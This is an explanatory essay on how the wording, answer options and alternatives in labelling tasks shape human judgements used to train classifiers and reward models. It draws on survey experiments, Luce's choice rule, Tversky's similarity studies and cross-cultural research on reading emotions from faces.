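# How the wording of labelling tasks shapes what models learn from human judgements

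## What are raters asked, and what does a model learn from their answers?

Developers usually rely on human judgement to build programs that sort photographs, flag abusive posts or write answers to questions. A company or laboratory shows items to people, called raters, asks them something about each item, and stores their replies. These replies become training data, which the program learns from by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs come close to the raters' replies.

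Besides the items, the designer of a labelling task has to choose the question, the answer options, the instructions, the order and the screen layout. A task version is one complete combination of these. If two task versions produce different labels for the same items, or if models trained on those labels differ, the difference is a wording effect, even if only the order of two screens changed.

### One photograph and six kinds of question

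Suppose the item is a photograph of a terrier on a kitchen floor. A rater could face any of these questions about it.

| Kind of question | Example | What the answer records |
|---|---|---|
| Label choice | "Is this a dog, a cat or a fox?" | The best fit among several named labels |
| Single-label check | "Is this a dog, yes or no?" | Whether one proposed label fits |
| Resemblance judgement | "How much does this look like a dog?" | Closeness to one category, with no rival named |
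| Open-ended labelling | "What is this?" | The rater's own words: "dog", "terrier", "somebody's pet" |
| Rating | "How good is this photograph, from 1 to 7?" | A position on a fixed scale |
| Pairwise preference | "Which of these two photographs is better?" | An order between two items |

In a label choice, the rater picks one label from a list of named alternatives. An experimenter who already counts "dog" as correct would call "cat" and "fox" foils. A single-label check asks about one label at a time, so a rater can truthfully say yes to "dog", "terrier" and "animal" in turn. If all three appear in one label choice, the rater must choose only one.

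Some of these kinds of judgement overlap. A resemblance judgement is defined by its content (a single category with no rival) and a rating by the form of its answer, so "How much does this look like a dog, from 1 to 7?" is both. Raters can also judge resemblance by comparison, for example by saying which of two photographs looks more like a dog.

These forms are much older than machine learning. In *Opinion-Attitude Methodology* (1946), the Stanford psychologist Quinn McNemar found opinion researchers using yes-or-no questions, ratings, lists to tick or rank, preferences between two alternatives, statements to agree or disagree with, and open questions. He also warned that if three people score 4, 6 and 8 on an attitude scale, a researcher can claim only their order, since nothing shows that the two gaps are equal. Ratings of photographs have the same weakness. A rater may see a larger improvement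 from 2 to 4 than from 5 to 7, but a training program that uses the scores as ordinary numbers treats the two steps as equal.

### Two meanings of "forced choice"

Researchers call a task "forced choice" when the rater must pick one of the options given. The term covers two kinds of task that measure different things. In label choice, the rater sees one item and picks a label for it ("Is this a dog or a cat?"). In item choice, the rater sees two or more items and picks the one that best fits a description ("Which of these looks more like a dog?"). Pairwise preference is an item choice in which the description is "better" or "preferred".

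Label choice requires at least two labels, so every answer is relative to the labels offered. Item choice can use a single category, so a rater who is shown a terrier and a sofa and picks the terrier as more dog-like has made no judgement about cats or foxes.

Item choice is also limited because one item always wins, even when neither fits the label. Asked whether a sofa or a blank wall is more dog-like, a rater might well pick the sofa because it has four legs. A record containing only the winners would not show how poorly the sofa fits the label.

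The question "Which of these two looks more like a cat than a dog?" is a mixed case, because it presents two items, as an item choice does, but names two categories. If the items are the terrier and a teapot, most people asked simply which looks more like a cat would presumably choose the terrier, which has fur, ears and a tail. Adding "than a dog" makes the teapot a reasonable answer, because the terrier looks far more like a dog than like a cat, while the teapot looks like neither. Raters are now judging the difference between an item's resemblance to a cat and its resemblance to a dog, rather than just how closely it resembles a cat. Readers therefore can't tell whether a question involves a rival category from the number of pictures shown, or from an article that reports only "forced-choice data" without the text of the question.

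### Three uses of the answers

A classifier takes an item and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. During training, the program compares these probabilities with the label the raters gave, then adjusts its internal numbers so that this label gets more probability next time. If seven out of ten raters chose "dog" and three chose "fox", the developers can train on the majority label or on the shares themselves, 0.7 and 0.3, which make up a soft label. Either way, the classifier learns from answers to one particular question, including whatever that question ruled out. For example, one collection of tweets, widely used in research on detecting abuse, treats hate speech and offensive language as mutually exclusive, so no tweet can be labelled as both. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, thought this too restrictive and too hard for raters, so they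 allowed both labels when they collected new ones for 3,000 of the tweets. A classifier trained on the older labels would learn, in effect, that a hateful tweet is not an offensive one, a rule that came from the form of the question and may match nobody's opinion.

A reward model assigns a single number to an output, such as a language model's answer or an image generator's picture. Developers train it on ratings, so that the number comes close to the score raters gave, or on choices, so that the chosen output gets a higher number than the rejected one. They then use the number to select among outputs or to train another model to produce outputs that score well. Suppose an image generator has made two pictures of a terrier and raters prefer the first. They may have found it sharper, cuter, or closer to what the user asked for, but the training data record only that they preferred it. A model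 trained to raise the score is therefore trained toward whatever the raters took "better" to mean.

A generative procedure uses each choice immediately to decide what to show next. The program displays two pictures, the rater picks the one that looks more like a dog, and the program keeps the winner, makes a variation on it and asks again. Over many rounds the pictures move towards whatever the choices favour, and those pictures are the result. A slant in the question therefore affects both the raters' answers and the pictures that later raters see. Asking which picture is "more like a dog than a cat" could move the procedure towards pictures with no catlike features, which are not necessarily the most typical dogs.

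In all three cases, the system usually receives the items and the answers but not the question that raters were asked. A developer who reads the output as "the probability that this is a dog" assumes that the question made no difference.

### The forbid/allow experiment

Survey researchers have tested that assumption on their own questions for more than eighty years, and their evidence applies fairly directly to labelling tasks. Stephanie Eckman, a survey methodologist, notes in the abstract of her talk *Bringing Survey Methodology to Machine Learning* (2023) that the tools for collecting training data resemble web surveys because both present a stimulus and a fixed set of responses.

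Donald Rugg published the best-known test of question wording in 1941. It used what pollsters call a split-ballot design, which Frankovic describes in *Forbid Or Allow?*. A random half of the sample heard the question "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Logically, answering no to the first question amounts to answering yes to the second, yet 75 per cent of the first group would not allow such speeches and only 54 per cent of the second would forbid them. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap of 21 percentage points.

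Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. Frankovic adds that "allow" may suggest approval as well as permission, and that people without strong views may decline to endorse either verb. If the last explanation is right, some respondents had no fixed position for a better question to uncover and said no to whichever proposal they heard.

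Later experiments mostly found an effect in the same direction, but its size varied widely. In the 1989 General Social Survey in the United States, 19 per cent of respondents said the law should forbid marriages between black and white people, but 32 per cent said the law should not allow them. When the survey asked about a speech by an "admitted communist", the wording made practically no difference, 34 per cent against 35. Bregje Holleman's meta-analysis of forbid/allow research since 1940, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (published online in 2010), found that the asymmetry held up across questions and experiments. The effect was quite large on average but varied hugely. Part of that variance was associated with the complexity of the issue in combination with the way the question was written, which Holleman took as a sign that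 the strength of people's attitudes matters. There is therefore little reason to expect that subtracting a fixed number of points would correct for the word "forbid".

Wording can also change what people attend to before they answer. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments, with 655 participants, in which people read arguments for and against things such as genetically modified organisms and euthanasia. People asked to consider forbidding these things moved further from their initial attitudes than people asked to consider allowing them. The article also reviews earlier work finding that people give more weight to good features when choosing one of two options, such as dishes, and more weight to bad features when rejecting one. Wording could affect pairwise preference labels in the same way. "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is worse?" should produce opposite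 choices, but the work on rejection is a reason to check whether they do.

### Other changes of form

The forbid/allow questions differ in a verb. Other survey experiments vary the features that distinguish kinds of labelling questions. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews many of these experiments.

"Do you favour X?" and "Do you favour or oppose X?" generally draw similar answers. Replacing "oppose" with a real alternative, as in "Do you favour X or Y?", often draws very different ones, although not always. In several experiments that made this change, the alternative arguably introduced a new issue, so respondents were answering a different question. Asking raters to choose between labels, instead of asking whether a single label applies, is a similar change.

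Giving people a list of options also changes their answers. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job, giving some of them five options and letting the others answer freely. Of those given the list, 59.1 per cent chose important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. The nearest category among the free answers, stimulating work, drew 21.3 per cent. Chances for advancement drew 17.2 per cent with the list and 1.8 per cent without it. Nearly 60 per cent of the free answers fitted none of the five options, but almost everyone who saw the list picked something from it, so the researchers could not have learned from the closed answers alone how much the list had missed. They then rebuilt the list from people's free answers, and the new one still covered only 58 per cent of free answers. Even so, Schuman and Presser had indirect evidence that a well-made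 closed question sometimes classifies people more accurately than an open one.

Yes-or-no questions can bias answers towards "yes", since some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, 59.6 per cent agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When the statement was reversed, only 43.2 per cent disagreed, although the two figures should have matched. People also answer questions they know nothing about. When asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, 30 per cent gave an opinion, but only 10 per cent or less did so when there was an explicit "no opinion" option. A labelling task without a "cannot tell" button may be collecting similarly uninformed answers.

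### Why opinions move more than facts

Kern and colleagues, drawing on survey research, state that opinion questions are more sensitive to wording and order than factual questions. Kalton and Schuman's distinction between the two types helps to explain why. A factual question, such as one about hourly pay, has a true value for each person, which somebody could in principle look up elsewhere. Respondents can try to report that value however the question is worded. Opinions can't be looked up in this way, their subject is more abstract and harder to pin down, and some respondents have no settled view, so the wording can affect the answer more.

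The way a question is asked can also change answers about facts. Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone experiment on family income in which interviewers went through a series of thresholds. When they began at $5,000 and worked upwards, 37.5 per cent of respondents reported an income of $15,000 or more. When they began at $25,000 and worked downwards, 63.7 per cent did. That is a larger shift than Rugg's. A researcher with access to tax records could find out which version came closer to the truth. For an opinion, a split-ballot experiment can show that two wordings produce different answers, but it usually cannot show which wording is right.

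Much labelling falls between questions of fact and questions of opinion. Kalton and Schuman describe a class of "judgement or perceptual questions", which combine fact and evaluation, such as whether a neighbourhood has street noise or whether one's health is good. "Is this a dog?" is nearly factual when the photograph is sharp, but becomes a judgement when the picture is blurred or the animal might be a wolf. "Is this tweet offensive?" is always a judgement, and "Which answer is better?" is mostly opinion. Kern and colleagues point out that these distinctions affect how to interpret differences between the labels that two versions of a task produce. If an item has one correct label, the differences are noise in the training data, which a developer can hope to reduce. If the answers to both versions are equally valid, changing the question also changes the concept that the model learns.

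## Why does naming the alternatives change the answer?

Raters who pick a label from a list are comparing labels, so the share of "husky" answers depends on the other labels as well as on the picture. In 1959 the American psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule for such choices. Under his rule, changing the list can change the answers a great deal even when the raters' impression of the picture stays the same.

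### Luce's choice rule

Give each label a strength, a positive number that stands for how well it matches the item. The probability that a rater chooses a label is then its strength divided by the summed strengths of all the labels offered:

P(label) = strength of that label ÷ sum of the strengths of all labels offered

Suppose a photograph of a dog in the snow matches "husky" with strength 4, "malamute" (a larger sled dog of similar build) with 3, "wolf" with 2 and "coyote" with 1. If the task offers these four labels, the strengths add up to 10, and "husky" should get 40 per cent of the answers. Without "malamute", the sum falls to 7 and the share of "husky" rises to 57 per cent. If the rivals are instead "teapot", "bicycle" and "cloud", with strengths of 0.1 each, the sum is 4.3 and "husky" gets 93 per cent. Although the photograph matches "husky" equally well in every version, a developer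 who turned the answers into soft labels would store 0.40 from the first version and 0.93 from the last. Classifiers trained on these labels would learn very different levels of confidence about the photograph.

Each label's share depends only on the ratios between the strengths. If a second photograph were so blurred that it matched each of the four animals a tenth as well, with strengths of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, "husky" would still get 40 per cent. Label choices therefore can't distinguish a sharp picture that resembles several animals from a poor one that barely resembles any, unless the list includes an option like "none of these". Raters judging resemblance could say that the blurred picture doesn't look much like a husky.

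Luce's rule is also common outside psychology. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, treat it as equivalent to the multinomial logit model, which economists use extensively. People who build classifiers know the same formula as softmax. The classifier computes a score for each label, raises e to the power of that score to get a positive strength, and divides each strength by the sum of the strengths of all the labels on its list. Its probability for "husky" therefore also depends on which other labels are on the list. Some procedures that generate pictures from people's choices also assume that people choose by Luce's rule.

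### Resemblance to a category and evidence against a rival

Two different probabilities help to explain what each kind of question measures. The probability of the item given the category, p(item | category), describes how common such an item is among the category's members, for example how often a picture of a husky looks like this one. Designers intend a resemblance judgement to track this quantity. Label choice tracks p(category | item, options), the probability that the category is correct, given the item and given that one of the listed options must be correct. Bayes' rule connects the two:

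p(A | item, options) = p(item | A) × p(A) ÷ sum of p(item | category) × p(category) over all options

Here p(A) is how common category A is before anyone looks at the item. The formula is Luce's rule, with p(item | category) × p(category) as the strength of each category. The alternatives affect only the sum in the denominator, so they can change the answer to a label choice without changing p(item | A).

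The two probabilities can even favour different items. Suppose each animal has a single measurement, x, and that two equally common categories, A and B, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance 1. The mean of A is 0 and the mean of B is 2. The density of A, which describes how thickly its members cluster around each value, is proportional to e^(−x²/2). It peaks at x = 0, so that is where an item most resembles A. The density of B is proportional to e^(−(x−2)²/2). Dividing the first density by the second gives the odds of A over B, and taking the logarithm leaves a straight line:

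log odds of A over B = −x²/2 + (x − 2)²/2 = 2 − 2x

Because a straight line has no peak, every step away from B raises the odds of A, even when that step also leads away from A's centre.

| x | Density of A, as a share of its peak | Probability of A when the options are A and B |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.03% | 99.995% |
| −2 | 14% | 99.8% |
| 0 | 100% | 88% |
| 1 | 61% | 50% |
| 2 | 14% | 12% |

A rater who tracks density would pick x = 0 if asked which item looks most like an A. If asked which item looks more like an A than a B, the same rater should prefer −2 to 0, and −4 to −2, although category A has almost no members that far out. The items at −2 and 2 are equally far from A's centre and resemble A equally, yet label choice gives A 99.8 per cent at −2 and 12 per cent at 2.

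When the two variances are equal, the log odds of A keep rising as x moves away from B. If B has a variance of 4 instead, it is wide enough to have members on the far side of A, so the log odds peak at x = −2/3. The best A by label choice is still on the side away from B, but fairly close to the centre of A.

Adding a label can also stop the drift. Suppose the list includes a third category, C, as common as the others, with mean −2 and variance 1. A's distribution hasn't changed, but A now has a neighbour on each side, so its probability is highest at x = 0 instead of at the far left. It reaches 79 per cent there, and at x = −2 it drops from 99.8 per cent to 12 per cent.

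### Do the strengths stay fixed?

Luce's rule assumes that a label keeps the same strength whatever else is on the list. It follows that the odds between two labels never depend on the others. "Husky" beats "malamute" by 4 to 3 with or without "wolf". Researchers call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, write it as an equation that must hold for any two options x and y and any two lists, L and M, that contain both:

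P(x | L) ÷ P(y | L) = P(x | M) ÷ P(y | M)

The shares themselves may change. Adding "malamute" to the list cuts the share for "husky" from 57 per cent to 40 and reduces the shares for "wolf" and "coyote" by the same fraction.

Adding a near-synonym to the list can break this property. Suppose raters split evenly between "husky" and "wolf", and the designer adds "sled dog", which matches the picture exactly as well as "husky" does. Raters who saw a dog would probably divide between the two dog labels, while those who saw a wolf have no obvious reason to change their answer. "Wolf" would then keep its 50 per cent and the dog labels would get 25 each, so the odds of "husky" to "wolf" would fall from 1:1 to 1:2. Luce's rule instead gives each label a third, which would lower "wolf" from 50 per cent to 33.

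*Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson and Benson, 2020) calls this the similarity effect, in which similar options split the chooser's preferences, as similar candidates split votes in an election. It describes two other "context effects", meaning violations of independence. In the attraction effect, an inferior option makes a better version of the same thing more desirable. In the compromise effect, people tend to prefer a middle option.

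### Tversky's faces and countries

In the "sled dog" example, people's answers shift without any change in how they see the picture. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that the available options can also change how similar two things seem. According to his diagnosticity principle, people give more weight to features that help them sort the available items into groups. *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) quotes his illustration, in which the feature "real" is useless for sorting actual animals, because they all share it, but becomes useful once the set includes a centaur or a mermaid.

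Tversky tested the principle with drawings of faces. In this item-choice task, participants saw a neutral face above three others and picked the one most similar to it. Two of the three were always the same, one frowning and one smiling. The third was a second smile for one group of 50 people and a second frown for another group of 50. Other participants sorted the faces into pairs and mostly put the two matching expressions together, which left the neutral face paired with the remaining face.

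The similarity choices followed the same pattern. The original frowning face got 44 per cent of choices when the extra face smiled, but only 12 per cent when it frowned. The original smiling face got 42 per cent and 80 per cent in the same two cases. The odds between these two faces thus went from about even to nearly 7 to 1 in favour of the smile, which violates independence. Tversky and his colleague Itamar Gati ran a similar experiment with 20 sets of countries. In one set, people chose which country was most similar to Austria from Sweden, Hungary and a third option, either Poland or Norway. The shifts across the sets averaged just under 12 percentage points.

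Evers and Lakens examined a simpler explanation, which Medin and colleagues had proposed earlier. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face is closer to a frown, and half think it is closer to a smile. If the choices are two smiling faces and one frowning face, the people who favour smiles split between two faces, while those who favour the frown all pick the same one. The shares then move in the direction Tversky predicted, although nobody's judgement of the faces has changed. This is the similarity effect again, which Evers and Lakens call substitution.

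Rankings can separate the two explanations. A second smiling face may draw first-place rankings away from the original, but it gives nobody a reason to rank the original below the frown. Evers and Lakens therefore ran four preregistered replications in which participants first chose the most similar item and then ranked all three. The table gives their results in percentage points. Positive numbers are shifts in the direction Tversky predicted. The choices column has two figures because they measured the shift separately for each of the two options that stayed on the list.

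| Items and participants | Shift in choices | Shift in rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 254 Dutch students | −6.3 and 0.8 | −2.9 |
| Faces, 202 American online workers | 13.8 and 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Countries, 198 participants in a Dutch laboratory | 5.6 and 9.8 | −1.2 |
| Countries, 201 online workers | 1.2 and 7.4 | 1.2 |

Across the four studies, the standardised effect on choices was small, at 0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.43. The effect on rankings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.25, so it may well be zero. Evers and Lakens could not clearly explain why the American workers ranked the faces as Tversky's principle predicts. That result could be a false positive, or the effect may occur only under conditions that nobody has identified.

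Some evidence suggests that naming the alternatives also changes perceived similarity. Evers and Lakens mention an earlier ranking experiment with geometric shapes, by Medin and Kroll, in which the ordering favoured the diagnostic option in 55 per cent of trials, compared with 50 expected by chance. Substitution also can't fully explain Tversky's result with the faces. If people only divided their choices between matching faces, two frowns together should get at least as large a share as one frown facing two smiles, but the two frowns together got 20 per cent and the single frown got 44. However, those figures come from groups of 50, and the larger Dutch replication found nothing like them. I think substitution is well supported, and a change in perceived similarity is possible but probably small.

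Substitution changes only the recorded shares, so a developer could still recover the raters' views by asking them to rank the labels or judge each one separately. But if the options changed which features the raters weighed, the rankings would change too, and recalculating the shares would not recover what the raters would have thought with a different list.

### What violations do to the simple model

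Violations of independence also appear outside the laboratory. Seshadri and colleagues tested it on surveys of travel in the San Francisco Bay Area, with 5,029 observations of trips to work and 3,157 of shopping trips, and rejected it with a p-value of 10⁻⁷. In hotel bookings, Tomlinson and Benson found that people picked more expensive hotels when the options on their screen had high star ratings. They note that such correlations don't establish that the star ratings caused the choices.

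Some questions can't be answered by judging each option independently. Seshadri and colleagues also used choices in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the other two. A mountain is the odd one out next to two beaches but not next to a beach and another mountain, so no fixed "oddness" score for each photograph could produce both answers. The researchers held back a fifth of these choices from training, and a model that let the options affect one another predicted that fifth better than the simple model did.

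A developer who assumes independence holds can measure strengths with one list and calculate the shares for any other. If it doesn't hold, Seshadri and colleagues warn, predictions for new choices could be very wrong. In the "sled dog" example, the shares with all three labels on the list were 50 per cent for "wolf" and 25 per cent each for "husky" and "sled dog". If the developer removes "sled dog" and applies Luce's rule to the remaining shares, the prediction is 67 per cent for "wolf" and 33 per cent for "husky". But the raters haven't changed their minds about the animal, so they would go back to 50 per cent for each.

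More flexible models can represent these effects, but they need more data. Seshadri and colleagues' pairwise model lets every option raise or lower the attractiveness of every other option. For ten labels, it has 89 free parameters, compared with nine for Luce's rule and 4,097 for a model that allows any pattern of choice on any list. They prove that choices from lists of a single size can't determine the pairwise model's parameters, however many choices are collected. A project that always shows the same ten labels, or always shows two answers side by side, has this kind of data. They could still make predictions from the photograph data, where every choice involved three pictures, but they had to add an assumption that favoured small parameters.

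A related limit applies to models that learn to score items. In *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions*, Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier (2018) point out that if items are sorted by fixed scores, the order of any two items can't depend on the others. In their numerical example, item a ranks above item b when the third item is c but below it when the third item is d, and no set of fixed scores can reproduce both orders. A reward model that gives each output a single score regardless of the alternatives has the same limit.

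According to Decision Science News, Luce intended the axiom behind his rule as an elegantly simple theory whose failures would show which assumptions needed elaborating, and he deliberately left out similarity and context effects. The husky percentages are best read the same way, as showing how much competition between labels can change the answer on its own. A real group of raters could depart from them, particularly if some of the labels overlap.

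### Learning a category by contrast

The alternatives can also affect what people think a category is like, before they label anything. *Isolated and Interrelated Concepts* (Goldstone, 1996) describes a continuum from isolated concepts to interrelated ones, which are influenced by other concepts. When a concept is relatively isolated, people rely more on features that don't help distinguish it from others, and they categorise its prototype, or average member, better than a caricature. They make little use of those features when the concept is interrelated, and they categorise the caricature better.

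In this research, a caricature is an item that differs from its own category's average in the direction away from the average of the other categories. In the two-category example, x = 0 is the prototype of A and x = −2 is a caricature. Goldstone, Steyvers and Rogosky (2003) predicted that people would categorise the prototype relatively well when a concept was fairly independent of others, and the caricature relatively well when the concept was closely related to others. Two experiments supported the prediction. One varied the labels of concepts that people learned at the same time, and the other varied the order of the categories during learning. So caricatures can gain their advantage from how people learn, as well as from how a researcher questions them afterwards.

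Contrast can distort memory too. The abstract of *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* (2009) reports that changing the available response options systematically distorted people's perceptions of new categories, energy sources and political categories. The University of Texas at Austin's *People Likely to Form Extreme Perceptions of Reality While Learning* (2010) describes the result for power plants. People who assessed categories at opposite ends of the pollution scale, such as coal and wind, came to see coal plants as more polluting than they were and wind plants as less polluting. They also found it easier to reason about a category when they contrasted it with one at the other extreme.

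The direction of these errors matches the algebra. Remembering coal as dirtier than it is makes it easier to tell coal from wind, just as x = −2 is easier to classify as A than x = 0. The same memory would mislead someone estimating how much an average coal plant pollutes.

Labelling work might have a similar effect. A rater who spends a day sorting photographs into "dog" and "wolf" could finish with a more extreme idea of a wolf than they started with. If so, resemblance judgements collected after the sorting would differ from those collected before it. These studies don't test that directly, and an adult who has seen thousands of dogs may be harder to influence than a participant learning a new category.

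### Rivals that raters supply themselves

The discussion so far has assumed that people judging resemblance consider alternatives only when the question names them. A sceptic could object that raters think of their own. Someone asked "How much does this look like a husky?" may think of malamutes unprompted and give the picture a lower score because it could show one. The rater would then be choosing between labels, even though the question didn't list them.

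We can state the objection using Luce's rule. Suppose two raters answer the single-label check "Is this a husky, yes or no?" about the same photograph. Both think it matches "husky" with strength 4, and the strength of "no" is the summed strength of whatever else comes to mind. A dog breeder who thinks of malamutes (3) and wolves (2) would say yes 44 per cent of the time, or 4/(4 + 3 + 2). Someone who thinks only of a cat and a fox, with strengths of 0.1 each, would say yes 95 per cent of the time. Their apparent disagreement about the photograph comes entirely from the alternatives they imagined.

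The work on contrast supports part of this. People who learned about coal by comparing it with wind may well carry an exaggerated view of coal into a question that mentions only coal. The abstract of *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* also mentions cases where people judge extreme or ideal members of a category, rather than average ones, to be highly typical. A resemblance judgement can therefore depart from p(item | category) even when the wording names no alternatives.

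Naming the alternatives can change the answer because raters don't always think of every relevant one themselves. In Schuman and Presser's survey about jobs, people picked "chances for advancement" from a list far more often than they mentioned it unprompted. In the contrast experiments, changing the response options was also enough to change how people saw the categories.

Raters may also choose a different example when they imagine the alternatives than when the question names them. A rater who thinks vaguely of many other animals compares "husky" with alternatives on several sides, much as A had B on one side and C on the other, so the best husky would stay near the centre of the category. A question that names only "wolf" sets up a comparison in one direction, which favours huskies that look as little like wolves as possible.

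Researchers could test this objection by asking raters, after a resemblance judgement, which other animals they had thought of, and then seeing how the same raters respond when the task names "malamute". If the objection is right, raters who had already thought of malamutes should hardly change their answers, while raters who know the breed but hadn't thought of it should become less likely to say "husky". If both groups changed equally, imagined rivals would be a poor explanation of the wording's effect.

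## Do raters agree less when they answer in their own words?

If a list of labels helps to produce agreement, raters who see no list should agree less. Psychologists have compared the two methods longest in studies of emotion in faces. Charles Darwin used versions of both for his 1872 book on emotional expression. Gendron, Hoemann and colleagues (2020) recount in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* that people who labelled photographs of faces in their own words gave Darwin widely varying answers. He also sent correspondents abroad questions that named the emotion, such as "Is astonishment expressed by the eyes and mouth being opened wide?" In *Facial Expressions*, the psychologist Paul Ekman (1999) agrees with Darwin that some expressions are universal, but objects that such wording often suggested the answer Darwin wanted.

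### Russell's criticism and Ekman's reply

Modern researchers mostly used label choice, in which they showed people in many countries photographs of facial expressions and asked them to pick an emotion from a short list in their own language. Ekman pooled the results from 31 groups in 21 countries (counting several African countries as one), with lists of six to ten words. A majority picked the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21 countries, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. In the six cases without a majority, the expected word was the most common answer.

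James Russell, another psychologist, had questioned this evidence in *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression?* (1994). He objected to forced choice, to having the same people judge all the faces, and to preselected photographs of posed expressions. A year earlier he had tested a photograph that Ekman had co-published as an expression of anger, varying the options people could choose from. A majority called the face contemptuous with one set of options, disgusted with another, and frustrated with a third. When the list offered both "anger" and "frustration", an average of 12.5 per cent chose "anger".

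Under Luce's rule, any strong alternative takes some answers away from "anger", so a fall in its share is expected. Russell's result is a bigger problem because each version produced a majority answer, and these answers contradicted one another. A researcher who had run only one version would have seen good agreement and had no reason to doubt the label.

Ekman answered that if emotion words had nothing to do with the faces, people choosing among them would disagree, as they would if the list contained nonsense syllables. But they agreed, both within and across cultures. This agreement shows that people connect the words with the faces, but not that they would have thought of those words themselves. Someone who sees only that a face is unpleasant and agitated could still choose "anger" if nothing else on the list fits as well.

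Ekman drew on free answers that Carroll Izard had collected in Britain, France, Greece and America, and that Boucher and Carlson had collected in America, in Malaysia and among the Temuans, an aboriginal group in Malaysia. He reports that people chose similar words within and between cultures, and that these resembled the words on the lists. He also argued against Russell using Russell's own data. Russell and two colleagues had asked English-speaking Canadians, Greeks and Japanese to label photographs freely. The most frequent answer was the expected emotion in 17 of the 18 combinations of culture and emotion. The exception was a "fear" photograph that the Japanese participants most often called surprise. Matsumoto and Ekman (2004) consider the doubts about forced choice answered, partly because free answers and matching faces to short stories gave comparable results.

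Ekman counted how often the expected word was the most common answer, and a word can be the most common with 30 per cent of the answers. The list could therefore raise agreement substantially without changing which word is most common. Lorette (2021), in *Investigating Emotion Perception via the Two-Dimensional Affect and Feeling Space*, concludes from later research that even Western participants agree less with the intended emotion when they label freely. Ekman's count is enough for a developer who trains only on the most common label, and the list may do little harm in that case, but a developer who stores soft labels also needs each label's share of the answers to be accurate.

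Some researchers still see no problem with lists. *The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition* compared answers chosen from a list with open ones and concluded that the results refute the concern about lists. It recommends standardised tests for uses such as diagnosing deficits in emotion recognition. A list could well be adequate for that, since it might raise everyone's score and still identify the people who have difficulty, but training a classifier to report what people see in a face is a more demanding use.

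### Adding "none of these"

In *The forced-choice paradigm and the perception of facial expressions of emotion* (2001), Frank and Stennett tested a simple remedy by adding the option "none of these terms are correct" to the list of emotion words. Participants still agreed on the expected labels at above-chance rates, but the artificial agreement on incorrect labels disappeared. When they judged a novel expression, they chose the "none" option. Adding four more emotion words to the list did not change the pattern of agreement.

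This is good evidence that people's answers from a list reflect more than being forced to choose. The result with extra words seems to conflict with Russell's experiment, where most people chose "frustration" instead of "anger". Both results can be true if the effect depends on which words a researcher adds, and "frustration" is presumably a much closer alternative to "anger" than most emotion words are.

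Adding a "none" option also only partly fixes the training data. Raters can use it when every label is bad for a face, but a rater who would have said "frustrated" may accept "anger" as near enough. Raters may also differ in how poor the fit must be before they choose "none". When they do choose it, the developer still doesn't know what the right label would be.

### The Hadza study

Gendron and colleagues compared free answers with a forced choice among Americans and the Hadza, semi-nomadic hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. In the first experiment, 43 Hadza and 45 American adults looked at six posed faces and said in their own words what each person was feeling. The Hadza answered in their own language, Hadzane, or in Swahili, and a Hadza member of the research team translated. The table shows the share of participants who used the expected emotion word or a synonym.

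| Pose and expected emotion | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Scowl (anger) | 67% | 69% |
| Smile (happiness) | 44% | 78% |
| Wide eyes (surprise) | 15% | 76% |
| Pout (sadness) | 12% | 76% |
| Wide-eyed gasp (fear) | 7% | 67% |
| Wrinkled nose (disgust) | 0% | 69% |
| Average | 24% | 73% |

The Hadza agreed about the scowl almost as well as the Americans did, but they also gave the word for anger more often than the expected word when shown the pout, the gasp or the wrinkled nose. So even on Ekman's more lenient count, the Hadza answers don't match the predicted pattern for at least half of the faces.

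Many Hadza participants described actions instead of feelings, which they could not have done if they had been choosing from a list of six emotions. Action words appeared in 49 per cent of their answers and 6 per cent of the Americans'. Among the Hadza participants, 58 per cent said the smiling person was laughing or smiling, and 42 per cent said the pouting person was crying.

The choice of photographs probably raised the American figures. Before the experiments, at least 75 per cent of an American online sample had rated each face as showing the intended emotion. Russell had objected to this kind of preselection, though here it affects the comparison between the two groups more than it affects the low Hadza figures.

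In the second experiment, which used item choice, participants heard a short story about an emotional event, with an emotion word in it, and picked the matching face from two. The analysis covered 48 Hadza and 48 Americans. Gendron and colleagues varied the pleasantness and arousal (how activated or calm the person looks) of the foil, the face they counted as wrong. A smile and a pout differ in both respects, but a scowl and a gasp are both unpleasant and highly aroused, so a participant needs something else to tell them apart. The next table shows the estimated probability of picking the expected face, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

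| How the foil differed from the target | Hadza | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness and arousal | 80% | 90% |
| Pleasantness only | 77% | 87% |
| Arousal only | 62% | 83% |
| Neither | 64% | 87% |

Hadza participants picked the expected face 16 percentage points less often when neither pleasantness nor arousal could rule out the foil than they did with the easiest foils. The American figure fell by only three points. Much of the Hadza agreement therefore seems to have come from telling pleasant faces from unpleasant ones, which makes it weaker evidence for universal recognition. With the closest foils, they still picked the expected face more often than chance for fear (72 per cent) and anger (61 per cent), but the 59 per cent for disgust was not reliably different from guessing.

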